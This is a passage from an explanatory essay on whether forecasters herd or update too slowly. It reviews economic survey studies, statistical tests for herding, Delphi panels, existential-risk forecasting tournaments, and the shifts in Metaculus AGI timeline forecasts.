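outcome − consensus forecast = a + b × latest revision of the consensus + error.

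If the consensus moves as far as it should, b is zero. If b is positive, the consensus moves too little, so outcomes tend to be higher than the consensus after it rises and lower after it falls. In the partial-adjustment example, the crowd went from 10% to 18% when the evidence supported 30%. The remaining 12 points are 1.5 times the 8-point revision, so b would be 1.5. In general, b is w/(1 − w), where w is the weight on the old average, so a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a b of 1. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence of slow adjustment in American and international surveys.

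Copying could cause this drift, but so could infrequent updating. If everyone who updated went straight to the right number, a λ of 0.5 would mean that half the forecasters left their forecasts unchanged each quarter. Dovern and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of forecasters had changed theirs at least once in the previous three months, so infrequent updating explains only a small part of the drift.

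They also ran Nordhaus's test on each person's forecasts. Individual revisions trended too, but only a third to a half as strongly as revisions of the average. In 29 of 31 countries, the average forecast drifted more than the individual forecasts that went into it.

This is some evidence against copying as the main cause, because in the copying crowd described earlier, each person's forecast drifts exactly as much as the average. But random errors could hide some of the drift in individual forecasts. If an economist's forecast is too high one month by chance, it will probably fall the next, which partly cancels out any trend. Averaging removes most of these errors and leaves the trend.

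### How the average can lag when individuals overreact

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied Coibion and Gorodnichenko's method to individual forecasters as well as to the consensus. It used 22 series of forecasts from two American surveys, each with about 40 forecasters at a time, covering growth, unemployment, housing, interest rates and other subjects. The consensus usually moved too little, as before, but individual forecasts usually moved too much. After someone raised a forecast, the outcome tended to be below it.

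Both can be true because each forecaster sees only part of the evidence. Suppose everyone forecasts inflation of 2%, and then something happens that will raise it to 3%. Each economist gets a different clue, perhaps from clients or a favourite statistic. The clues are right on average, but each is so unreliable that a rational person would move her forecast only a quarter of the way towards the figure her clue suggests. These economists overreact by half, so they move 37.5% of the way.

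One economist's clue points to 5%, so she raises her forecast to 3.125%. On her evidence, 2.75% would have been right, so she has overreacted. But across a large group the errors in the clues cancel, and the average clue is 3%. The average forecast therefore rises only to 2.375%, although the group's clues together show that inflation will be 3%. The consensus has underreacted, even though everyone in the group overreacted. (An overreaction of a half is realistic: Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more than they should.)

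The consensus can drift even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the economists weigh their clues correctly and each gets a new, equally unreliable clue every month. The average forecast rises from 2% to 2.25%, 2.4%, 2.5% and 2.57%. No economist could predict her next revision from her own clues, but anyone who watched the average would soon see which way it was going.

The economists in this example don't copy one another, and the drift would shrink if they paid more attention to one another's forecasts. When the average rises to 2.25%, an economist who knows that everyone moved a quarter of the way toward their own clue can work out that the average clue was 3%, and forecast 3% immediately. A drifting consensus may therefore mean that forecasters make too little use of other people's forecasts, which is the opposite of herding. Dovern and colleagues point out that their forecasters could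 probably see one another's numbers from the month before, so many of them seem not to have used this information.

Economists still disagree about how common individual overreaction is. Jeff Fuhrer studied two surveys of professional forecasters and one of American consumers, and concluded that individuals in all three significantly underreact to news. Bordalo and colleagues also found underreaction in individual forecasts of short-term interest rates, and cite earlier work finding that consensus forecasts of companies' long-term earnings growth overreacted. The evidence that the consensus lags on most economic statistics is stronger than the evidence for any one account of how individual forecasters behave.

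### A test for staying too close to the consensus

Drift alone can't show whether forecasters herd, so economists have also looked at where each forecast lies relative to the consensus. Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati published the best-known test of this kind in 2006.

Suppose the consensus forecast for inflation is 2%. An economist expects 4%, but she doesn't want to stand out, so she publishes 3%. If her real view is sound, inflation will usually be above 3%. Herding therefore makes forecasts above the consensus too low and, by the same logic, forecasts below it too high. Anti-herding does the reverse. If she publishes 5% to attract attention, inflation will usually be below 5%.

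The test turns this into a single figure. Suppose an economist has made 100 forecasts, 40 above the consensus and 60 below it. Of the 40, 16 (40%) were higher than the outcome. Of the 60, 27 (45%) were lower than the outcome. The two percentages average 42.5%. If she had always published her honest middle estimate, the average should be about 50%. A lower figure suggests herding and a higher one anti-herding. But with only 100 forecasts, chance alone would produce a gap of 7.5 points or more about one time in seven, so these results would be weak evidence of herding.

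Averaging the two percentages keeps surprises that affect every forecast from biasing the test. If an oil crisis pushes inflation above every forecast, none of the forecasts above the consensus is too high and all of those below it are too low. The two percentages are then 0% and 100%, which still average 50%.

*Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) lists 20 earlier studies of herding among economic and business forecasters, which used various tests and definitions. Seven reported herding, six of them before 2004. All seven studies from 2010 to 2013 reported anti-herding, and at least some of them used the Bernhardt test. Forecasters may have changed, but Clements shows that the choice of test could also explain the difference.

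### How noise passes for herding and for its opposite

The main alternative to the Bernhardt test looks at revisions. If economists who were above the consensus last quarter tend to lower their forecasts this quarter, the test counts this as herding.

Suppose an economist expects 2% inflation, like everyone else, but publishes 3% because of a spreadsheet mistake. Next quarter she corrects it and publishes 2%. On the revision test, she seems to have herded, because she moved from above the consensus back to it. On the Bernhardt test, she seems to have anti-herded, because her 3% was above the consensus and probably above the outcome as well. She did neither, because she never looked at the consensus.

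Clements proves in general that noise, meaning anything in a forecast that doesn't make it more accurate, produces apparent herding on the revision test and apparent anti-herding on the Bernhardt test. The noise could come from a fixed belief about long-run growth, a poor statistical model, or a habit of forecasting high inflation because the forecaster's employer particularly dislikes underestimating it.

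Overconfidence also adds noise to the Bernhardt test. The Estimize users who gave their own information too much weight without looking at others' forecasts would look like anti-herders, although they weren't trying to differ from anyone.

Slow updating can also mislead both tests. In the crowd where nobody copies and 40% of people update each week, the average after the news is 18%, and someone who hasn't returned yet is still at 10%. When she returns, she moves to 30%. The revision test counts this as herding because she was below the average and then moved up. But the Bernhardt test counts her old forecast of 10% towards anti-herding, because it was below both the average and the 30% that the evidence supported.

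Clements ran both tests on forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, with about 150 people for each forecasting distance. For inflation, about 60% appeared to herd on the revision test, while about half appeared to anti-herd on a regression version of the Bernhardt test. These were largely the same people and forecasts, so the two results can't both be taken at face value, and noise would produce both.

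Clements's third test, adapted from one by Giampiero Gallo, Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon, estimates how much weight an economist's new forecast gives to her own previous forecast and to an older consensus. In his model, noise changes the two weights but not their sum, which stays at one. A sum below one would be a sign of herding. Few forecasters had a sum that differed significantly from one, and Clements concludes that the evidence for herding or anti-herding is "far from compelling".

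Some herding could still be present despite that conclusion about the evidence. Someone who averaged her previous forecast with the old consensus would pass the third test, because the two weights of one half add up to one. Noise can also mask herding on the Bernhardt test. Herding lowers the figure and noise raises it, so an overconfident economist who shades her forecasts towards the consensus could score exactly 50%.

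### Exchange-rate forecasters

The same conflict appears in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt. They studied monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, some going back to the mid-1990s. Most of the forecasters worked for investment banks, and a typical currency had 40 to 50 of them at a time. The table compares the paper's results with those for American inflation.

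| Test | US inflation | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Appear to herd on the revision test | About 60% | 46% |
| Appear to anti-herd on the regression version of the Bernhardt test | About 50% | About 50% |
| Score above 50% on the Bernhardt test itself | More than 80% | 77% |

The middle figure for exchange rates is an average of the paper's results for each currency and forecast horizon. Fewer than 2% of cases in those results show herding. These results don't match the paper's summary, which gives 31% for anti-herding and 18% for herding.

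The result of the revision test also depends heavily on which consensus the forecasters are assumed to have seen. The 46% comes from comparing each forecast with a consensus that was several months old. When Allayioti and Garratt used the consensus from the same month, which forecasters might not have seen yet, nearly 90% appeared to herd. Clements had warned that if an economist differs from her colleagues because she has private information that becomes public the next month, the gap between them will close whether or not she looks at their forecasts.

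Allayioti and Garratt lean towards anti-herding. They suggest that banks that advise on currencies compete for clients, and that a bold forecast that comes true is better advertising than one that everybody made. This is plausible, but the forecasts were also very noisy. One month ahead, the typical error of the average forecast was 30% to 53% larger, depending on the currency, than the error from assuming that the exchange rate would stay the same. Forecasts this poor would probably score above 50% on the Bernhardt test even if nobody was trying to stand out.

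Other evidence does point to herding. In *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data*, Keppo and Satopää (2024) modelled people who receive partly overlapping information over time and care about both accuracy and agreement. They fitted the model to surveys of share-price forecasts and estimated that forecasters put 37% of their effort into being similar to one another. Herding fell during the 2007–2008 financial crisis and rose afterwards, much as it did in Jia and colleagues' study of economic surveys, where it averaged 19%.

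These estimates depend on how well the models account for the information forecasters share, because any similarity the models don't attribute to shared information can look like herding. Even taken at face value, the estimates imply a modest effect. In Morris and Shin's formula, if a forecaster's private estimate and the public one are equally precise, putting 19% of her effort into agreeing with others raises the weight she gives the public number from 50% to 55%, and putting in 37% raises it to 61%.

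### Do forecasts on Metaculus move too little?

Forecasting websites ask for probabilities, so Augenblick and Rabin's test applies to their forecasts. Movement (the sum of squared revisions) should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, and a sticky forecast moves too little.

In the earlier example, a report would move a 20% forecast to 50% with probability 0.25, or otherwise to 10%, and both figures were 0.03. Suppose the crowd instead always takes two equal steps, from 20% to 35% and then 50%, or from 20% to 15% and then 10%. The expected movement is

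0.25 × (0.15² + 0.15²) + 0.75 × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.015.

Uncertainty still falls by 0.03, so the crowd has moved half as much as it should. When a crowd adjusts only partially, giving the old average a weight of w, the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty is (1 − w)/(1 + w). This ratio is 1/2 when w is 1/3, and 1/4 when w is 0.6.

The test can detect gradual updating after news, but it can't detect every kind of delay. A crowd that ignores a piece of news for three months and then takes it all in at once makes the same jump as a prompt crowd, only later. Augenblick and Rabin show that someone who misses a signal altogether can also pass.

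Noise has the opposite effect to stickiness. If a forecast varies randomly around the right value, the noise adds movement without reducing uncertainty. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the 20% extra movement that Augenblick and Rabin found among geopolitical forecasters. In their simulations, someone who really believed 50% would have had to report anything from about 25% to 75% to produce that much.

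They also tested sports betting prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange. After they removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal on average. Everyone on Betfair can see the current price before betting, so a visible number doesn't always make a crowd slow to revise. But Betfair users who notice a predictable drift can make money by betting on it, which should help to remove it, and Metaculus users have much less reason to correct one.

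Figures exist for 5,335 Metaculus questions up to March 2023, including 199 about AI. They cover the second half of each question's life because early community predictions are less reliable.

| Questions | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,335 | 0.0238 | 0.0191 | 1.25 |
| 199 about AI | 0.0219 | 0.0144 | 1.52 |

The community prediction moved about 25% too much overall and about 52% too much on AI questions. A sticky crowd should have moved too little. However, neither result rules out rational updating: tests on individual questions gave average p-values of 0.43 for the full set and 0.41 for AI. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the forecasts were rational.)

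### How much the Metaculus figures can show

An average p-value is a poor summary of thousands of questions, because a small bias on most of them can add up to very strong evidence while barely changing the average. Each question also has too little movement to test on its own. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, and a typical Metaculus question has about 0.02. All 5,335 questions together have about 127, which is plenty, but the AI questions together have about 4.4, which is barely enough.

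A pooled test of the AI questions might not settle the matter either. Their average excess (movement minus the fall in uncertainty) is about 0.0075. With 199 independent questions, this would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the excess across questions were below about 0.054. One jump from 30% to 50% produces an excess of 0.08, so a few large jumps could easily make the average imprecise.

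The ratios in the table divide one average by another, as Augenblick and Rabin recommend. Calculating a ratio for each question and then averaging the ratios gives −43 for all questions and −3.9 for those about AI. These averages mean very little, because uncertainty hardly changed on many questions, and dividing by a number close to zero can give a very large positive or negative ratio.

Random jitter could also hide a sticky crowd. The figures use about 90 dates per question, so about 45 fall in the second half. If the community prediction jittered by one percentage point at each date, independently of the last, this would add about 0.009 to movement. If copying had also halved the movement that real news should have caused, from 0.019 to about 0.0095, the total would be about 0.0185, almost exactly the same as for a rational crowd. Jitter this large may be unrealistic on busy questions,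 where one new forecast hardly changes the median, but many questions have few forecasters.

Across 1,374 resolved questions, community predictions with more excess movement tended to be less accurate (excess movement had a correlation of 0.26 with the Brier score). Overreaction could cause this, but so could surprising events, which make forecasts move a lot and make the earlier ones score badly. Passing the test for excess movement wouldn't show that a crowd is accurate. On AI questions, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.237 over the life of a question, compared with 0.126 on all questions. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

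Another problem with AI forecasts is that many questions may depend on the same surprises. Suppose the community gives an AI milestone a 10% chance, and then an unexpectedly capable model justifies 30%. If the prediction jumps at once, movement is 0.04 and uncertainty rises by 0.12, so the excess is 0.16. If the prediction takes two equal steps, movement is 0.02 and the excess is 0.14. Stickiness reduces the excess slightly, but both crowds still seem to move far too much.

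Across many unrelated questions, the more common cases in which nothing happens and the forecast falls balance surprises like this, but they may not do so across 199 questions about one fast-moving technology. If AI progress repeatedly surprised forecasters in the same direction, a crowd that was slow to respond could still show a ratio above one. Nordhaus's test would be a useful check because it directly measures whether revisions continue in the same direction. Even then, the questions would have to come from periods with different news, since a run of real surprises can also look like drift.

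## Do expert panels converge when members see one another's numbers?

Published forecasts seldom show whether someone revised her forecast because of the consensus or because of something else she learned. Expert panels can provide better evidence, because organisers often record each member's estimate before she sees anyone else's, then show her the group's figures and ask again.

### How a Delphi panel works

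The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the best-known procedure of this kind, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. It is meant to keep a committee's range of knowledge while making it harder for the most senior or most talkative member to decide the answer. Rowe and Wright (2001) describe the classical version in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*.

In the first round, members list the issues they think matter, and a facilitator turns these into a questionnaire. In the second, members answer it privately with numbers, and the facilitator sends everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, without names. In the third, members can change their answers, and the facilitator may ask anyone outside the middle half to explain their answer, also anonymously. The rounds continue until the answers are fairly stable, and the final forecast is the average or median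 of the last round. Most experiments skip the first round, and many leave out the explanations.

Answers generally get closer together over the rounds, but this needn't make the forecast better. Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 60%. If they learn that the median is 20% and each moves a third of the way towards it, their new answers are about 13%, 17%, 20%, 33% and 47%. The range has shrunk from 50 points to 33, but the median is still 20%.

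A panel can seem to converge even when nobody changes their mind. Rowe and Wright note that members tend to drop out after each round. If the person at 60% leaves after the first round, the range of forecasts falls to 30 points and the median to 17.5%.

### Is the last round better than the first?

Delphi panels are usually more accurate than a plain average of people's separate answers, according to Rowe and Wright. In the 16 studies they counted that compared the two, Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and about the same in two. But only five of the 12 found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those five may have used the same data. Delphi was also more accurate than ordinary group meetings in five studies and less accurate in one.

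Part of the improvement may come from thinking about the question twice. In some experiments, researchers asked a control group the same questions again without showing it other people's answers. The comparisons suggested that the feedback given to the Delphi panels, in most cases only averages or medians, had been useless or even harmful.

Members' knowledge also matters. In a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own fields and less accurate on other questions. People who know little about a subject have good reason to move towards the median, even though it only combines the guesses of others who know just as little.

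Rowe and Wright tested different kinds of feedback in 1996. One group answered again with no feedback, another saw the means and medians, and a third saw other members' reasons but no averages. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to make them more accurate, and they improved the most. The other two groups' larger changes did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend showing members everyone's reasons along with the average.

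An exchange can help only if panel members have something different to contribute. In a 1990 experiment by Janet Sniezek, all the members had the same information, and Delphi did no better than a plain average. Talking face to face doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. Two studies found that panels were more accurate when members discussed their estimates in person before revising them, three found no notable difference, and one found that Delphi was more accurate.

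### Why forecasting teams did better

The Good Judgment Project, a research group led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested teamwork in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency began in 2011. It randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone after seeing the crowd's forecasts, or to join online teams whose members could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that the teams were the most accurate.

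In the Estimize experiment too, seeing other people's forecasts made individuals more accurate, but it made the average less accurate. The Good Judgment Project, however, had many separate teams, so an error that spread through one didn't have to spread through the others.

Team members could also exchange reasons. Suppose two members start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each finds news that triples the odds. Both enter 43%. If they see only each other's numbers, they will probably conclude that they agree and stay there. If they talk, they may discover that one has read about a court ruling and the other about an unrelated poll. Together, the two pieces of news multiply the odds by nine, giving 9 to 4, so both should move to 69%. If both had read about the same ruling, they should have stayed at 43%.

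The pair can't distinguish these cases from the numbers alone. Copying couldn't have taken them to 69% either, because group members who move towards one another's numbers stay within the range of their first answers.

Sharing reasons may not explain the whole advantage of teams. People in teams may also work harder, or enjoy forecasting more and update more often.

### A tournament that hardly changed anyone's mind

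If exchanging reasons helps, well-informed people who do it for months should move closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams containing only superforecasters or only experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's summary of its arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments and accurate short-term forecasts. On questions that nobody could check for decades, they offered money for predicting what other participants would say.

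On one question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3% (Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament*, 2023). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion.

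Suppose the groups had started at 3% and 0.4%, and each had moved a third of the way towards the other, as people typically do in experiments on advice. They would have ended at about 2.1% and 1.3%, closing two-thirds of the gap. The tournament is therefore evidence against the idea that people automatically move towards the numbers they see.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that the AI experts and superforecasters converged somewhat on AI risk even though the superforecasters became more sceptical, so the experts must have lowered their estimates by more than the superforecasters did.

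On at least one question, the experts moved a long way, probably in the wrong direction. They first expected the most expensive AI experiment by 2030 to use $10 billion of computing, but lowered their forecast to $180 million after the discussions. By the summer of 2023, McCluskey could already cite an estimate of up to $150 million for Anthropic's next model. A leaked figure of $63 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 was also well above the $35 million that the median superforecaster had predicted for 2024.

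The medians also hide an enormous spread. Among superforecasters and experts who gave a probability of AI extinction above zero, the lowest 5% of answers were below about one in a million, and the highest 5% were above 37%. Those two figures differ by a factor of nearly 400,000, which makes the eightfold gap between the groups' medians look small. (Seven people said exactly zero.)

### Independence, stubbornness or a first number that stuck?

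Many participants may hardly have encountered the other side's best arguments. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one participant described hastily written notes, teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames, and waits of more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details of the question. Another participant doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. McCluskey thought the useful discussion was mostly over within a couple of weeks, and that spreading it across 59 questions left too little time for the main disagreements.

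Arguments sometimes swayed the participants they reached. McCluskey made progress with a participant who doubted that an AI could understand causality by pointing him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. McCluskey's own estimate of the risk of extinction from non-human causes rose from 0.01% to 2% after someone suggested that aliens might attack.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly about the distant future, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by a mistake. In support, they note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

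But people who honestly agree about the next few years can still disagree about the next eighty. Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts of how well AI would do on three tests by 2030. Even when the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, would exist by 2070, their median forecast for the chance of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what such an AI would do, and short-term forecasts offer little evidence about that.

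Participants may also have anchored on their own first numbers. The organisers asked everyone for a forecast before the discussions, and some experts had held their views for years. Someone who has just written 3% may adjust only slightly from it, whatever the argument. We can't distinguish that person from one who considered the arguments and still thinks 3% is right. To test for anchoring, the organisers could have asked a random half of the participants for a number only after the discussions.

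The Institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most did not want to change their answers. Over roughly the same period, according to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasts of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. This contrast is only weak evidence of anchoring, because the Metaculus forecasters were different people answering a different question.

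A lack of change also doesn't show that the first forecasts were independent. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, and many people in it worry about AI. Some participants could have picked up their community's numbers before the tournament, then defended them against everyone else's.

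The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. This may not be evidence for the sceptics' view, because superforecasters made up 88 of the 159 people who answered the question about AI extinction. A sceptic who assumed that others agreed with her would often have predicted their answers well.

*Assessing near-term accuracy*, the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI progress. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast was more accurate than individual ones by about one standard deviation. Participants' errors must therefore have differed enough to partly cancel out. Short-term accuracy did not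 correlate with beliefs about extinction.

### The panels since 2025

In June 2025 the Institute began surveying a new panel about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which covered 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Members can compare their forecasts with other people's after the Institute reports a survey's results, so when it repeats a question, they may have seen the group's previous answer, as in a very slow Delphi panel.

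Even first answers can share an anchor. Everyone who answered a question about the percentage of American work hours AI would assist in 2030 saw a current figure of 2%. A later version of the same research gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%, and some people might have gone higher if they had seen the newer figure.

The median forecasts of experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in these surveys, but individuals still disagreed widely. Differences between experts' forecasts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

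Experts could also disagree and still mostly be wrong in the same direction. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the median expert expected the best AI to score 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September.

The first repeated question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The paper compares the same people's average answers about nine months apart, which gives some evidence about whether members copy the published results.

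| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups' forecasts went up, and the superforecasters passed the experts' old average of 7.86. If they had only been moving towards each other's published answers, the experts would have come down and the superforecasters would have stopped short of 7.86. New evidence about AI probably explains most of the shift, although copying could have added to it.

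Individuals also moved in different directions. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by that much. The other 74% moved by a point or less, but that isn't strong evidence of stubbornness, because one point on this scale separates credit cards from electricity.

Some of the panel's questions give members a reason to follow the group even if their own views don't change. One question asks what percentage of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. A member who thinks progress will be rapid, but knows that most of her colleagues are hard to convince, should give a low number for "rapid", and the earlier results help her do this.

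*A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Institute reported the answers as probabilities. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. An expert could answer 23% because she is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", or because she thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will. In the first case, she thinks there is no chance that a majority will choose "rapid".

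The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its expert panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. These figures aren't comparable with the 3% from the 2022 tournament, which was for extinction. Superforecasters were not always less worried than the experts. Their median probability that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 was 70%, compared with the experts' 62%.

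Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Panel members who see only a median forecast for economic growth can't tell which of these disagreements explains why other forecasts differ from their own.

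## Do AI risk communities herd on a few people's numbers?

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss risks from AI, answered a survey about whose AI timelines they deferred to. Each could rank up to three choices. According to *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), the two most common answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had written a long report on when AI might transform the world. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone below these four.

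These names represent fewer separate opinions than they seem. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so they also counted the three, together with Cotra's report, as one cluster. One reader suspected that some of the people chosen less often deferred to the popular ones. If so, those who chose them were indirectly following Cotra or Kokotajlo.

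Suppose everyone in a very large community gives a weight of w to Cotra's date and the rest to their own estimate, and the errors in all these estimates, including hers, are independent and equally large. Her error stays in the community's average, as a shared language model's error would, so that average is only as accurate as the average of 1/w² independent estimates. That is nine estimates if w is a third and four if w is a half, even if thousands of people take part.

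Deference also makes revisions correlated across people. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date from 2050 to 2040. If w, the weight people give her forecast, is a third, everyone who heard about this would have moved their own date more than three years earlier. Deferring like this can be sensible for people who know little about AI, but it becomes a problem when they state the resulting date as their own view and the next person counts it as a second opinion.

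The survey has weaknesses. Anyone could respond, and respondents didn't have to say how much weight they gave each person. The distinction between deferring and having your own view is also vague, since someone who has checked one step of Cotra's argument might call the conclusion their own. Readers suspected that respondents overstated their independence, because these communities admire people who have worked things out for themselves. Metaculus got less weight than one reader had expected, so the numbers people copy aren't necessarily the ones a forecasting site displays.

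One survey respondent thought they had probably claimed an independent view when they really had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Their timelines were heavily influenced by knowing that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and that Kokotajlo had said five or seven years. They would have given both forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. That sounds more like anchoring than deference, because the forecasts influenced them more than they would have chosen.

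### The 2022 fall in Metaculus's AGI dates

Two long-running questions on Metaculus are *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The Decoder, a news site, describes the weaker system as one that can do tasks a typical college graduate finds easy, such as the maths part of a college admissions test. The forecast dates for both systems moved much earlier from early 2022. The forecast for the general system went from 2052 to 2035 by May, and the forecast for the weaker one went from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

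Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI might kill everyone, thought the forecasters should have seen this coming. On 18 April, after the Metaculus forecast had fallen by five years, he wrote on Twitter about watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether Metaculus would do better if it predicted its own forecast three years ahead. On 12 May, after another large fall, he said the news behind it hadn't changed his view.

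A LessWrong user called Jotto replied in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that a track record needs numerical forecasts made in advance, on questions clear enough that everyone can agree on the answer, and enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky could have entered his own dates on Metaculus but hadn't. He had explained that putting numbers on his intuitions might make them worse, and that talking about timelines could harm people's mental health. Jotto found neither reason convincing, but credited him for betting against Christiano and the economist Bryan Caplan.

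Yudkowsky answered that his April post had implicitly predicted another fall within three years, and that one had come within a month. Another defender pointed out that Yudkowsky had gone further in December 2021, when Metaculus was still at about 2052, by writing that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. The defender thought this deserved a little credit, and that people can say one forecast is wrong without having a record on hundreds of questions. That seems fair, but "well before 2050" covers many dates, and until the question resolves it is hard to say how much better any of them was than 2052.

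The April prediction deserves less credit because the date was so volatile. One commenter gave an 80% chance that the general date would fall by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five years in the same period. Both soon happened, as the date went from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later to March 2038. Even a rational forecast can move this much. If a date moves by about two years in a typical month, and is equally likely to move up or down, it has roughly a 60% chance of being at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and the same chance of being at least five years later.

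There is another problem with the charge, which is that conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities and not to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to AGI arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance to its arriving in 2060, and she will find out next year which is right. Her median is 2060. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2060, and on average it will be

0.4 × 2030 + 0.6 × 2060 = 2048.

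She can expect her median to fall by 12 years without making a mistake. Her probability of AGI by 2035 is 40% today, and the average of the probabilities she might hold next year is also 40%. To show that Metaculus users broke the rule, Yudkowsky would have needed a record of their probabilities of AGI by a fixed year.

He may still have been right that the forecasts were slow. The commenter who gave the 80% and 85% agreed that Metaculus medians change in predictable ways, and blamed a shortage of unpaid labour. The site had thousands of questions that needed constant updating, but only 601 people had earned more than 1,000 points, and some of them had done so in less than an hour. Such a shortage could leave forecasts out of date even if forecasters didn't copy each other.

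Forecasters also had plenty of news in common. Between late March and mid-May 2022, DeepMind, Google and OpenAI announced a series of strong models, including Gato, a single DeepMind system that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Gato came out on 12 May, the day of Yudkowsky's second post. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper later concluded on their blog, Planned Obsolescence, that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. If experts were surprised, many Metaculus users probably were too, and they would have revised their forecasts in the same direction without looking at one another's dates.

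The order of events doesn't suggest that the crowd was following its favourite forecaster. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo held early dates before Metaculus moved, but Cotra, whom the survey's respondents deferred to most, announced her ten-year revision about three months after the Metaculus forecast fell. The forecast also went back up by seven years between July and September, which neither slow copying nor a steady run of news would explain. It more likely rose because the figure depended on who had visited recently.

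Some readers interpreted the fall in the forecasts as a continuing trend. One fitted a straight line to the forecasts made from 2022 onwards and found that the predicted date for AGI moved 16 years earlier with each year that passed. Extending the line implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. Another reader looked at the same data and saw one steep drop in early 2022, followed by a flat and noisy period.

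### Later, then earlier again

Since 2022 the general date has moved in both directions.

| When | Metaculus date for general AI |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 fall | 2052 |
| May 2022 | 2035 |
| September 2022 | July 2043 |
| December 2024 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
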